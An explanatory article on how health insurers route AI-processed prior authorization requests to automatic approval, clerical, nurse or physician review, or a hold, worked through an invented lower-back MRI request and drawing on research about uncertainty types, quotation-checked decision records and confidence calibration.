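# Routing uncertain cases in healthcare AI: automatic handling, human review or hold

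## The five routes, followed through one request

Health insurers, hospitals and laboratories use AI to process large numbers of cases. A case is an item that needs a decision, such as a coverage request, a claim, a test result or an image. Software can finish many cases correctly by itself, but some need a person to look first, and others have to wait for a missing document. A routing policy is the set of written rules and thresholds that determine how each case is handled.

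Prior authorization in the United States involves every kind of routing decision. It is the approval an insurer requires before a patient receives a service, as a condition of paying for it. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) distinguishes it from claims review, which usually happens after care and determines whether the insurer pays and how much.

### Who asks, and who decides

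The request usually comes from the doctor's office, which sends the insurer a form and an explanation of why the patient needs the service. The National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (2025) lists what the insurer then checks: whether the service is medically necessary and suits the problem, whether something equally safe would cost less, whether the patient has reached a coverage limit, and whether the plan covers the service at all. Many insurers hire another company to do these checks. The biggest of these companies, EviCore, works for insurers that cover about 100 million people, according to ProPublica.

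The reviewer compares the patient's record with a written policy, and each condition in that policy is a criterion. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in simulated clinics and insurers. Each criterion in it includes the exact wording of the condition, the policy section it comes from and the relevant facts in the chart. A further rule states whether the patient must meet all the criteria or any one of them. The 25 insurer-side cases averaged about nine criteria, and the longest had 50.

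An approval is a letter that gives an authorization number, the procedures covered and the dates it is valid. A refusal means that the insurer won't pay. The Kansas Insurance Department's *Policy and Procedure Relating to Health Utilization Management Standards* (2007) still leaves the choice of treatment with the provider and the patient, though the effect may be much the same as a ban for a patient who can't afford the bill. Under the Kansas rules, the refusal letter must give the main reasons and explain how to appeal. The appeal goes to a clinician who neither made the first decision nor works under the person who did, and who reviews the case within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the care is urgent. If the refusal stands, people with private coverage can take it to a reviewer outside the insurer.

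Insurers turned down at least one request in eight last year across three large parts of the market, according to a KFF analysis in Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost*. AARP, the association for older Americans, reports that in 2022 insurers refused 3.4 million requests in full or in part in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal programme for older people. Patients and doctors appealed only 9.9% of those refusals and won, at least partly, in about 83% of the appeals. The 83% figure can't be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Appeals can also include new documents, so some of the overturned refusals may have been reasonable given the original file, but premature.

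### One MRI request, five ways

In this invented example, a family doctor asks an insurer to approve an MRI scan of the lower spine for a patient with back pain. The insurer's policy requires six weeks of documented treatment before a scan unless there is a warning sign of a serious condition.

Real policies are similar. Evolent (2026), a company that reviews requests for health plans, asks for six weeks of failed treatment within the last six months, with exceptions that include new muscle weakness and certain known cancers with new symptoms. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Imaging Guidelines* (2010) also include a six-week rule. Such rules exist because many scans for back pain don't change treatment. Among the patients studied in *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests*, about two-thirds of requests failed the criteria of three professional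 guidelines, and those scans rarely changed the treatment.

The invented insurer receives 10,000 requests a month for all kinds of services and has five routes for them. It lets only physicians and other specialists refuse requests on medical grounds, which also helps it comply with laws in some states that prohibit refusal by software alone.

| Route | Who acts | What they may decide | How the case leaves | First routed here each month (invented) |
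|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through processing | The system; no person looks first | Approval, if the record satisfies every criterion | With an approval, or to another route if a check fails | 6,000 |
| Standard review | Trained non-clinical staff | Administrative matters: identity, eligibility, codes | Back for sorting once staff have fixed the error | 300 |
| Clinical review | A nurse or other licensed clinician | Approval, after comparing the record with the clinical criteria | With an approval, or to a specialist, or to a hold | 3,000 |
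| Specialist escalation | A physician or other expert in the relevant field | Approval, partial approval or refusal | With a decision, or to a hold | 200 |
| Hold | A named person, who obtains a named missing item | Nothing about the request itself | When the item arrives or the deadline passes | 500 |

In the easiest version of the MRI request, the file is complete. The physiotherapist's notes show eight visits over seven weeks, the last of them ten days ago. The doctor prescribed an anti-inflammatory drug and wrote after a follow-up visit that the pain was no better. The system handles the request by straight-through processing: it finds a passage in the record for each criterion, confirms the patient's membership and the procedure code, and approves the scan.

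Now suppose the doctor's office has swapped two digits of the member number. The medical evidence is unchanged, but the system can't tell whose insurance this is, and an approval might go on someone else's record. So the request goes to standard review. A clerk looks up the name and date of birth, corrects the number and sends the request back, and the system approves it. A nurse could do the same job but would cost more.

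*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found this gap between clinical and clerical quality when it tested three commercial language models on 45 physician-validated scenarios. The models' letters scored above 97% on average, and evaluators detected no invented clinical facts, but the letters were weak on the administrative details that insurers require.

Under the Kansas rules, non-clinical staff may check that a request is complete and collect data, but may not interpret clinical information. URAC (2022), the nonprofit accreditation body whose standards Kansas adapted, counts even choosing which criteria to apply as clinical work. So the clerk who opens the MRI file to fix a number can't also decide whether the patient's treatment was good enough.

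In the third version, the patient never went to physiotherapy. The doctor wrote "gave back exercises, doing them most days, no better", and the patient took ibuprofen for seven weeks. Evolent accepts exercise at home only if a physician, physiotherapist or chiropractor supplied a prescription or plan, and a later note covers whether the patient completed it. The doctor's one line might satisfy both conditions or neither. Nothing is missing in the ordinary sense, and everybody agrees on what the note contains, but a nurse in clinical review has to judge whether it meets the criterion.

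AI agents have had trouble with this kind of judgement. Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed attempts by agents to do the work of insurers, clinics and care managers. In a leading type of failure, the agent misapplied a criterion, drawing the wrong medical or procedural conclusion even though it had seen the relevant evidence. Misreading the rule's text was a separate problem, accounting for 13.2% of failures. The agents ran on models from spring 2026, and newer models may well do better, but the two errors would still need different remedies.

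In the fourth version the patient had breast cancer four years ago, and the notes conflict. The doctor recorded normal strength in both legs. Three days later the physiotherapist wrote that the patient had begun to have trouble lifting her right foot. If the physiotherapist is right, the six weeks no longer matter, because new weakness is a warning sign and lifts the requirement. It could also mean that a tumour is pressing on a nerve, in which case a delay might cost the patient the use of her foot. The request goes at once to a physician who knows spinal disease. (This kind of expertise takes a large staff to supply. EviCore has more than 500 physicians in over 60 specialties, according to Evernorth's *How prior authorization brings value to patients and their health plans*.)

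Perhaps the system should just approve the scan, since the answer is most likely yes, but approval alone would not resolve the conflict between the notes, and the family doctor may not have seen the physiotherapist's. The specialist can call him, find out which note is right, and discuss whether the patient needs a different scan or needs to go to hospital today. URAC (2016) requires reviewers to have a way of following up safety problems they notice in a request until the problems are resolved. For urgent requests, the Kansas rules set a limit of 72 hours and call for a decision as soon as the clinical situation demands, which here means much sooner.

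In the last version, the doctor's letter states that the patient "completed physical therapy without relief" but gives no dates. The patient has no weakness and no history of cancer. The therapy may have lasted two weeks or seven, and it may have ended last month or last year. The insurer puts the request on hold, names the missing item (the attendance record from the physiotherapy clinic), sets a deadline, and makes one member of staff responsible for getting the record. Gaps like this are common. EviCore told ProPublica that the most common reason for its refusals is that doctors leave out necessary information.

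### Why the routes are not a ladder

The routes can look like a ladder, with the system handling the cases it is sure of and sending the rest to a clerk, then a nurse, then a physician as its confidence falls. Ryan Bohochik of Epic, which makes electronic health records, described a similar arrangement to Axios, saying that AI should eventually pull the details from the record and leave people only the toughest cases.

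EviCore's algorithm, which could approve requests but not refuse them, used a single number of this sort. Former employees told ProPublica that it scored each request by its chance of approval, such as 75% or 95%, and that the company could set the score below which requests went to its nurses and doctors.

A score like that can determine whether a person reviews a case, but not who that person should be. The system may be completely certain, and correct, that one request has no treatment dates, but the request still can't go through. If it were escalated, a spine surgeon would end up phoning a receptionist for an attendance sheet. The request with the swapped digits isn't difficult, but it still needs a person. The request with the conflicting notes might get a fairly high score, because new weakness alone would satisfy the policy. It needs a specialist because of what happens to the patient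 if everyone misses the weakness, which the chance of approval doesn't measure.

Whether software or a physician reviews a request also affects the outcome, even if the software never refuses anything. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, argues in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that the technology determines which cases could be refused. Her company's clients oppose insurers in these disputes, but her point is hard to deny, because a physician can only refuse a request that the system hasn't approved. Cigna, which owns EviCore, told ProPublica that the algorithms only speed up approvals, a claim that is compatible with Sutter's.

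Cases also move between routes. In the workflow that Chen and colleagues simulate, a nurse can approve a request, pass it to a physician or pause it for more information, and the physician can call the requesting doctor before deciding. The MRI request on hold could move to several other routes. If the attendance record shows seven weeks of therapy, the system can approve the scan. If most of the therapy turns out to have been exercise at home, a nurse has to judge whether that counts. If the doctor's office mentions during a call about the dates that the patient can no longer lift her foot, the request should reach a specialist within the hour.

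For this reason, the invented insurer's monthly figures count only where each request goes first. Its specialists will decide more than 200 cases, because nurses can't refuse requests, and any they can't approve or pause go to a specialist. The 60% that goes straight through is an assumption, but not an extreme one given the industry's own goals. TechTarget's *Major payers say they cut prior authorizations by 11%* reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers aim to answer 80% of electronic requests in real time.

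### What language models changed

Insurers sorted cases this way long before the current wave of AI. The Kansas rules of 2007 had clerical screening, then review by a nurse or other licensed clinician, then review by a physician or other clinical peer. Only reviewers at the last stage could refuse a request on clinical grounds. The rules also required a procedure for requests with too little information. KFF notes that insurers have for some time used decision trees, which are fixed sequences of yes-or-no questions, to generate approvals. URAC's *Health Utilization Management Accreditation v8.1* (2022) had a standard for "Automated-Only Review" next to its standards for human reviewers.

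The older software depended on structured data. EviCore's algorithm scored what the doctor's office had typed into a form, but much of what decides an MRI request is in free-text sentences like "gave back exercises, doing them most days". *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes how, in insurers' records generally, useful information in physicians' notes went unused because reading and coding it by hand took too much time and expertise, and different reviewers categorised the same material differently.

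Language models can read those notes. In *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests*, Claude and ChatGPT each judged the MRI requests against the guidelines, and their agreement with the guideline-based judgements ranged from substantial to nearly perfect. Carrying a whole case through an insurer's procedures is harder. The best agent Chen and colleagues tested completed 41.3% of the insurer-side cases, each of which required the right routing, records and letters as well as the right decision.

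KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states in which 84% used AI or machine learning for some task, such as prior authorization. Medicare is also testing AI-assisted prior authorization in six states through a programme called WISeR. Using AI changes where errors can arise. When a form asked whether the patient had completed six weeks of treatment, someone at the doctor's office ticked yes or no and was responsible for the answer. A language model instead infers the answer from the notes. Unless the insurer records which sentence the answer came from and what was doubtful about it, a nurse who picks up the case later has to start again.

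## Recording what is uncertain in a case

Because a single score like EviCore's can't choose among five routes, the insurer also has to record what kind of doubt each case raises.

### What a single score hides

Different problems can push a confidence score in opposite directions. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 quiz questions in three forms: with one right answer, with several right answers, and too vague to answer. They tested 16 ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty, and all 16 got worse at spotting bad answers once the test went beyond questions with one right answer. When several answers were right, the models looked unsure even when they answered correctly, because they spread their probability over all the good options. When the question was vague, they usually picked one reading and answered it confidently, so the scores indicated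 less uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers. None of the five models reasoned step by step before answering, and newer models may be better at noticing vagueness.

For the MRI request with the note "gave back exercises, doing them most days", the model might apply one reading of the policy and report high confidence, even though a nurse needs to judge whether the exercises count under that policy.

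*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) splits the uncertainty score in two. The system lists several readings of a question and answers each reading several times. If the readings differ in meaning, the question is ambiguous and somebody should ask what it means. If the answers differ within one reading, the model is unstable and a person should check its work. Among general-knowledge questions with high overall uncertainty, which a single score would have routed the same way, the models succeeded on 56.6% when their answers were fairly stable within each reading and on only 21.1% when they weren't.

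It seems safer for the insurer to have the model report specific findings about a file, and to let written rules turn those findings into a route, than to have the model pick the route itself. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three recent models the same 200 patient files, some complete and some partial, made from 50 synthetic cases. Each model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. At least two of the models made different choices in 137 of the files. One of them, Qwen, asked for more information in half of the files that were already complete. With the option to ask, Qwen avoided some of the wrong diagnoses it made when it could only diagnose or abstain, but it also missed some of the right ones.

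### Six sources of doubt

The table lists what those findings could be. The examples are invented.

| Source of doubt | Sign the system can detect | Example in an MRI request | Route that can resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No passage in the record answers a criterion | The letter mentions physiotherapy but gives no dates | Hold |
| Contradictory records | Two documents give different values for the same fact | One note has normal strength, another a weak foot | Standard review for administrative facts; clinical review for clinical ones; specialist escalation if one version would mean danger |
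| Ambiguous criterion | Readers split when they apply the wording to the same test cases | The policy doesn't define "treatment", and the patient exercised at home | Clinical review |
| Unfamiliar case | The case lies far from those used in testing | The patient is nine, and all the test cases were adults | Clinical review, or specialist escalation if the nurse lacks the expertise |
| Technical failure | A time-out, an unreadable page or a missing policy file | The physiotherapist's fax arrives as blank pages | A retry, then standard or clinical review, depending on which step failed |
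| Disagreement among competent clinicians | Qualified reviewers have decided similar files differently | A weak foot may come from nerve damage or from pain during the test | Specialist escalation |

Whether a file is missing information depends less on its size than on which documents it contains. An 80-page MRI file may still lack the one date that matters. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave models the same clinical cases with different combinations of history, examination, imaging and other tests, and measured how often the models answered correctly from each combination. They then trained the models' confidence to match those success rates, which cut one standard measure of confidence error by up to 60%.

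Missing information doesn't always matter, though. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed information from medical questions, and human evaluators judged that about 78% of the labelled cases no longer had enough for a safe answer. The rest could still reasonably be answered. So the system should report missing information only when a criterion depends on it. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) uses four labels for each criterion: met, not met, insufficient and not applicable. "Insufficient" describes the evidence in the record, and low confidence alone doesn't trigger it.

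The missing fact may also be one the insurer already has. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) gives the example of an appeal where the input doesn't specify the type of insurance. The appeal would succeed under Medicare's rules but fail under New York Medicaid's. A clerk can look up the type of insurance, so the case belongs in standard review and nobody needs to write to the doctor.

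To find contradictory records, the system has to keep reading after it finds an answer. If it stops at a doctor's note recording normal strength, it will miss the physiotherapist's note that contradicts it. Clinical notes can also conflict with the structured tables in a health record, and *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) treats comparing the two as a separate task.

An ambiguous criterion is hard to spot from one case, but the insurer can look for it before launch. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a group of readers whether a rule permits each of a set of test cases. They turn each reader's answers into a value from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), with 0.5 for a reader who can't tell. If x̄ is the average for a case, the disagreement score is

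d = 4 x̄ (1 − x̄).

Suppose ten nurses judge whether home exercise meets the six-week rule. If nine say yes and one says no, the mean x̄ is 0.9 and the score is 0.36. If they split evenly, the score is at its maximum of 1. Because the score is also 1 if all ten nurses are undecided, the method separates each reader's own indecision from differences between readers. The rule's ambiguity is the average score over all the test cases. Dong and colleagues also simulated readers with language models, and the results correlated with those from real people. However, they made this comparison in only one field, university rules on speech, so an insurer would do better to ask its own nurses.

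For unfamiliar cases, a chest X-ray system offers a useful design. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AT-CXR*, compute a confidence score and, separately, the distance of each image from a reference set:

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

Here z is the list of the image's measured features, μ is the average list for the reference images, and Σ describes how those features vary together. If D is higher than it is for 95% of the reference images, the system must run a further check or leave the image to a person, however confident it is in its first answer. The rule will also flag about one in 20 ordinary images, but confidence alone is a poor safeguard. In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) trained models on one set of medical exam questions and tested them on another. An uncorrected model gave confident wrong answers to about 21% of the high-severity questions.

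Technical failures are easy to detect but are often mislabeled. For example, a blank fax looks like a missing record, and if the case were put on hold, the insurer's staff would go looking for a document they already have.

Disagreement among clinicians is harder to identify because a system that reads one file has no second opinion to compare, so it has to rely on past cases that two reviewers decided differently. This kind of doubt also resembles doubt about an ambiguous criterion, except that the clinicians agree on what the rule means and disagree about the patient.

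The source of doubt also affects what the reviewer should see. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, most of them from one university hospital system. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71.0% wanted an AI to show the competing options. When the AI had seen too few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted the options, and 46.9% wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. The survey measured preferences and didn't test whether either display leads to better decisions.

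### Why the usual split doesn't choose a route

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, so more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the matter, as with a fair coin toss, and remains however much data is added. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) illustrates why the split is useful with two predictions that are both 70% uncertain. One may need more training examples because the model has learned too little, while the other needs a human reviewer because people disagree. An unfamiliar case fits the epistemic kind fairly well, and disagreement among clinicians fits the aleatoric kind.

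Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, concludes that nobody can call uncertainty reducible without specifying which data they can get, and from where. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss determines every answer in one region and has no effect in another. No amount of training data from the region where the toss has no effect will help, but a single observation from the other region resolves the uncertainty.

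The MRI request without dates is the same kind of case. One attendance record would show when this patient went to physiotherapy, but an insurer could train its system on ten million old requests and still not have those dates.

Goloburda and colleagues treat ambiguity separately from aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more data can't remove, because a short question to the right person often resolves ambiguity. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi liken ambiguity to aleatoric uncertainty, and *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) classifies doubt about what a user wants the same way.

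Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a model that has narrowed the possibilities to two, such as a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum under one definition, because the two possibilities disagree completely, but close to zero under another, because only two possibilities remain.

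*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for starting from the decision someone has to make. For an insurer, that means recording what would resolve each uncertainty and who can obtain it. The insurer can then also route technical failures, which are neither aleatoric nor epistemic, in the same way.

### The decision-basis contract

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, offer a detailed design for such a record. Their system checks whether a doctor's notes support the items on a bill. The "contract" is a set of fixed rules about what each part of the software must supply, and it works as follows:

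1. Ordinary code finds the edition of the fee catalogue that applied on the treatment date. If it doesn't find exactly one, the outcome is "not evaluable", and the language model never sees the bill.
2. Code checks whether each item exists in the catalogue, whether the bill exceeds the maximum number, and whether any two items exclude each other.
3. For each item with a rule, a language model reads the notes, the rule and the list of details the rule requires. It decides whether the notes support the item, contradict it or lack a required detail, and it supplies quotations and an explanation.
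4. Code searches the notes for each quotation, word for word. If a verdict of support or contradiction has no quotation that passes, it becomes "decision basis incomplete". A verdict that a detail is missing needs no quotation, since there is nothing to quote, but it lists the detail.
5. Code goes through the findings and picks the first outcome that applies, in this order: not supported, not evaluable, insufficient documentation, supported.

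A bill can come out as "supported" only if it passes every rule check and the notes support every item. If the model times out or returns an unusable answer, the bill can't pass. Engineers call this fail-closed design: a failure never becomes an approval. The opposite is easy to build by accident. Software that lists problems and approves a case when the list is empty will approve everything on a day when the model is down. (Under the contract, a bill can still fail outright despite a technical failure, if another finding requires it.)

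Leaving the final outcome to code also prevents outcomes that contradict the model's own findings. When Hölter and colleagues had the model Qwen3 14B handle a whole bill by itself, its output listed one item as having no rule in the catalogue but still labelled the bill as supported.

An insurer would need to make a few changes before using this for prior authorization. At the invented insurer, only specialists can refuse a request on medical grounds, so a clinical finding of "not supported" would have to send the request to a specialist. A bill needs support for every item, but the MRI policy accepts either six weeks of treatment or a warning sign. The code must therefore check whether either condition is met before it looks for the worst finding. Otherwise, a missing physiotherapy date could block the MRI for a patient with obvious weakness.

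Hölter and colleagues instruct the model to treat a required detail as missing when statements about it contradict each other. That is sensible for a bill, but the patient with two conflicting notes about her foot would be put on hold, waiting for paperwork, so the insurer needs a separate code for contradictory records.

The policies also need to be in a form that software can check. Hölter and colleagues start with a tidy catalogue, but coverage policies are long documents in ordinary prose. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) retrieve the relevant policy passages and organise them into explicit facts and rules, with a rationale that a human reviewer can check. Their method cut the cost of running the language model by 44% and improved accuracy by 4.5% on a measure that counts both missed and false findings.

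### How the contract performed

Hölter and colleagues tested the contract on 36 short synthetic cases, which they drafted with Claude and then curated. They ran four fairly small models on local machines. As a simple baseline, each model also received the notes, the bill and the whole catalogue for every case in one request and decided everything itself. A false acceptance is an answer of "supported" when another outcome was right, and would correspond to a wrong approval.

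| Model | Correct with the contract (of 36) | Correct with the baseline (of 36) | False acceptances with the contract | False acceptances with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The contract helped MedGemma most. With the baseline, MedGemma made 14 false acceptances in the 27 cases where one was possible. Gemma 4 got seven fewer cases right with the contract than with the baseline. None of its mistakes with the contract was a false acceptance, so they would have taken up reviewers' time or sent a case to the wrong person, but not approved anything by mistake. Gemma 4 also made no false acceptances with the baseline, so the contract prevented none on these 36 cases.

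The quotation check explains some of the loss. Across the runs of the contract and a variant of it, the check overturned 21 verdicts, 19 of which had been correct. One case had an explicit note that an examination had not taken place. Gemma 4 correctly found a contradiction but supplied no quotation, so the check changed the verdict to "not evaluable".

Listing the details that each rule requires helped the models notice when one was missing. All four did worse at this in a variant without the list. Gemma 4 caught 7 of 14 missing details instead of 13, and MedGemma caught none instead of 5. The wording of the list matters too. One entry required the type of wound "(small, superficial, uncomplicated)", but it was unclear whether the wound had to be all three.

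The test was small, with one run per model and a catalogue short enough to fit in a single request. The results give an insurer a reason to write out its criteria in detail, but a weaker reason to expect more accurate decisions. Stronger models may need less protection, although 36 cases are too few to reveal rare errors.

### What a quotation proves

A quotation that passes the check appears in the record but may not be relevant. In Hölter and colleagues' system, even a single matching letter can pass.

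More often, the quotation is relevant but does not fully support the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Most of the others had partial support. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so in many cases the model had quoted too little of the available evidence.

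The MRI request has the same weakness. "Completed physical therapy without relief" is a genuine quotation about the right subject, but it supports only the "therapy" part of the criterion, not "six weeks". A second check should therefore use only the criterion and the quotation to test whether the quotation supports every part of the criterion.

Other evidence in the file can still contradict a quotation that supports a finding. The doctor's statement that both legs have normal strength directly supports "no new weakness", but the physiotherapist may have written the opposite three days later. The system therefore has to search for passages against each finding as well as for it. Even then, the doctor may have been wrong, and no check of the text can reveal that.

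### A routing record for the MRI request

A routing record includes the criteria and evidence that Chen and colleagues list for each case, plus the type of doubt, the route and the reason. It also needs the policy version, which Chen and colleagues require their agents to cite, because rules change. In Hölter and colleagues' catalogue, the maximum number of blood samples rises from two to three between editions, so a bill for three samples that is wrong in December can be right in January. Hölter and colleagues also keep the model's original verdict when the quotation check overrides it, so an auditor can see whether the model or the check caused a mistake.

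An insurer can record only the uncertainty that is reported to it. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) points out that a prior authorization request carries a diagnosis code, which leaves out the alternatives the doctor considered. In its example, the two coded diagnoses account for 70% of the probability, and an insurer that receives only those does not see the other 30%.

Suppose one MRI request has two of the earlier problems: the letter gives no dates for the therapy, and the notes conflict about the patient's foot. Under version 4.1 of the fictional insurer's spine imaging policy, which is also fictional, the record could look like the one below.

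| Criterion | Evidence | Type of doubt | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active member and valid procedure code (section 1.1) | The form matches the membership file and the code list | None | Straight-through processing | Both checks ran and passed |
| Six weeks of documented treatment (section 2.1) | Doctor's letter, 20 November: "completed physical therapy without relief" | Missing information | Hold | The letter gives no dates; the clinic's attendance record would supply them |
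| Or a warning sign, such as new weakness (section 2.2) | Doctor, 16 November: "strength normal in both legs". Physiotherapist, 19 November: "trouble lifting right foot" | Contradictory records | Specialist escalation | If the later note is right, a nerve may be at risk |
| Whole request | All three documents | Missing information and contradictory records | Specialist escalation, same day | The possible harm from delay comes before the missing dates |

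The specialist who opens this record can call the doctor about the foot without reading the whole file. If the weakness is real, section 2.2 applies and nobody needs the dates. If it isn't, the request goes on hold until the attendance record arrives, and the specialist adds the result of the call to this record so the next reviewer doesn't ask about the foot again.

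## Estimating how likely the system is to be wrong

The routing record for the MRI request lists no doubt about the patient's membership or the procedure code. Such entries can still be wrong, and if every entry in a record reads "None", the approval goes out without human review. The insurer therefore needs to know how often the system is wrong when it records no doubts.

### What calibration means

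A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose the invented insurer has its clinicians decide 1,000 past requests again and compares their decisions with the system's. The figures in this table are invented.

| System's confidence | Requests | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
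| 99% | 700 | 665 | 95% | 4 points |
| 95% | 200 | 176 | 88% | 7 points |
| 87% | 100 | 79 | 79% | 8 points |
| All (average 97%) | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | 5 points |

Going by the average confidence of 97%, the insurer would expect 30 errors, but there are 80. The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which weights each row's gap by its share of the cases:

0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 5 points.

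A calibrated score can still be useless for routing. If the system gave every request 92%, its calibration here would be perfect, but the insurer could not tell which 80 requests to check. The score also has to rank wrong answers below right ones. Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

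Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, fitted on labelled cases. Hossain and colleagues found that it calibrated medical models as well as their own more elaborate method, with less computation. On yes-or-no questions, however, it doesn't change the order in which cases are ranked. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave a better ranking in the same tests.

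Many developers don't check either property. The review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

### From one criterion to a whole request

Suppose a policy has nine criteria, about the average in *χ-Bench*, and the system judges each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it judges all nine correctly is 0.98⁹, or about 83%. With 50 criteria, as in the longest case in *χ-Bench*, the chance would be about 36%.

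Errors usually aren't independent, since one bad scan can spoil several findings in the same file. When errors cluster like this, more requests are entirely right. If all the errors fell on the same 2% of requests, the other 98% would be entirely right. If no two errors fell on the same request, 18% of requests would contain an error and 82% would be entirely right. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case. The insurer can find the true figure by counting the labelled requests in which every finding is right.

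Not every wrong finding leads to a wrong approval. If the policy requires all nine criteria, a request that meets them is approved automatically only if the system judges every one correctly, so about 17% of good requests go to a person unnecessarily. A request that fails exactly one criterion is approved only if the system misses that failure and judges the other eight correctly, which happens 1.7% of the time. Under such a policy, most of the accumulated error adds to reviewers' work. If any one condition is enough for approval, as with a list of warning signs, the error mostly produces wrong approvals, because each extra condition is another chance to find one met by mistake.

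### The model's own confidence

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The expected calibration error ranged from 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o. Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration.

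The subject of the question mattered more than the choice of model. The error across the six models averaged 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A correction fitted on all requests together could therefore leave an insurer's spine requests badly calibrated.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Within the GPT-5 family, the larger models were better calibrated. But *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, found that neither using larger models nor changing the prompts reliably corrected overconfidence.

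A model that is well calibrated on complete questions may also become poorly calibrated when something is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with 82.8% right and an average confidence of 80.9%. The researchers then replaced each right answer with the option "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69.1%. GPT-4o chose it twice as often, but it also gave wrong answers with high confidence to 42.8% of the questions, against 18.6% for GPT-5. The test was a little unfair, because only the right option was removed and the questions still contained all the facts. Even so, I would not expect a score calibrated on complete files to stay calibrated on files with missing pages.

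Stated scores also bunch at the top of the scale. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 on 69.2% of its answers, and the correlation between certainty and accuracy was at most 0.124 for any model. Bunching makes it hard to set a threshold because many cases share the same score. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested which diagnoses a small model run on a hospital's own computers could issue without a doctor's review (*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*). The model gave a probability of either 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases. With a target of 98% accuracy, the share of cases accepted automatically varied between 40% and 60%, depending only on how the researchers broke ties between equal scores.

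A program can also read the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote the answer. These scores rarely tie, but they partly measure how predictable the wording is. Qiu and colleagues ranked 551 emergency cases this way and accepted the top half. The model was right in 89.8% of those, compared with 84.0% of all cases.

The paper's own method did much better. It has the same model rate, on a five-level scale, whether the collected evidence is enough for a diagnosis, without showing it the earlier diagnosis or reasoning. The score comes from the probabilities the model gives to the five levels. Among the half of cases with the highest scores, 98.9% of the diagnoses were right. However, the method can't detect when the model misreads good evidence. One patient with an inflamed gallbladder had a high score because the file was complete, but the model had diagnosed simple gallstone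 pain.

### Repeating the question

When Qiu and colleagues ran that patient's case four more times, the model got it right every time. Disagreement among repeated answers can reveal this kind of instability. In a set of 599 abdominal pain cases, the model was right on 96.7% of the half ranked highest by the evidence score and 99.0% of the half ranked highest by agreement among five runs. Ranking by agreement took about five times as much computing.

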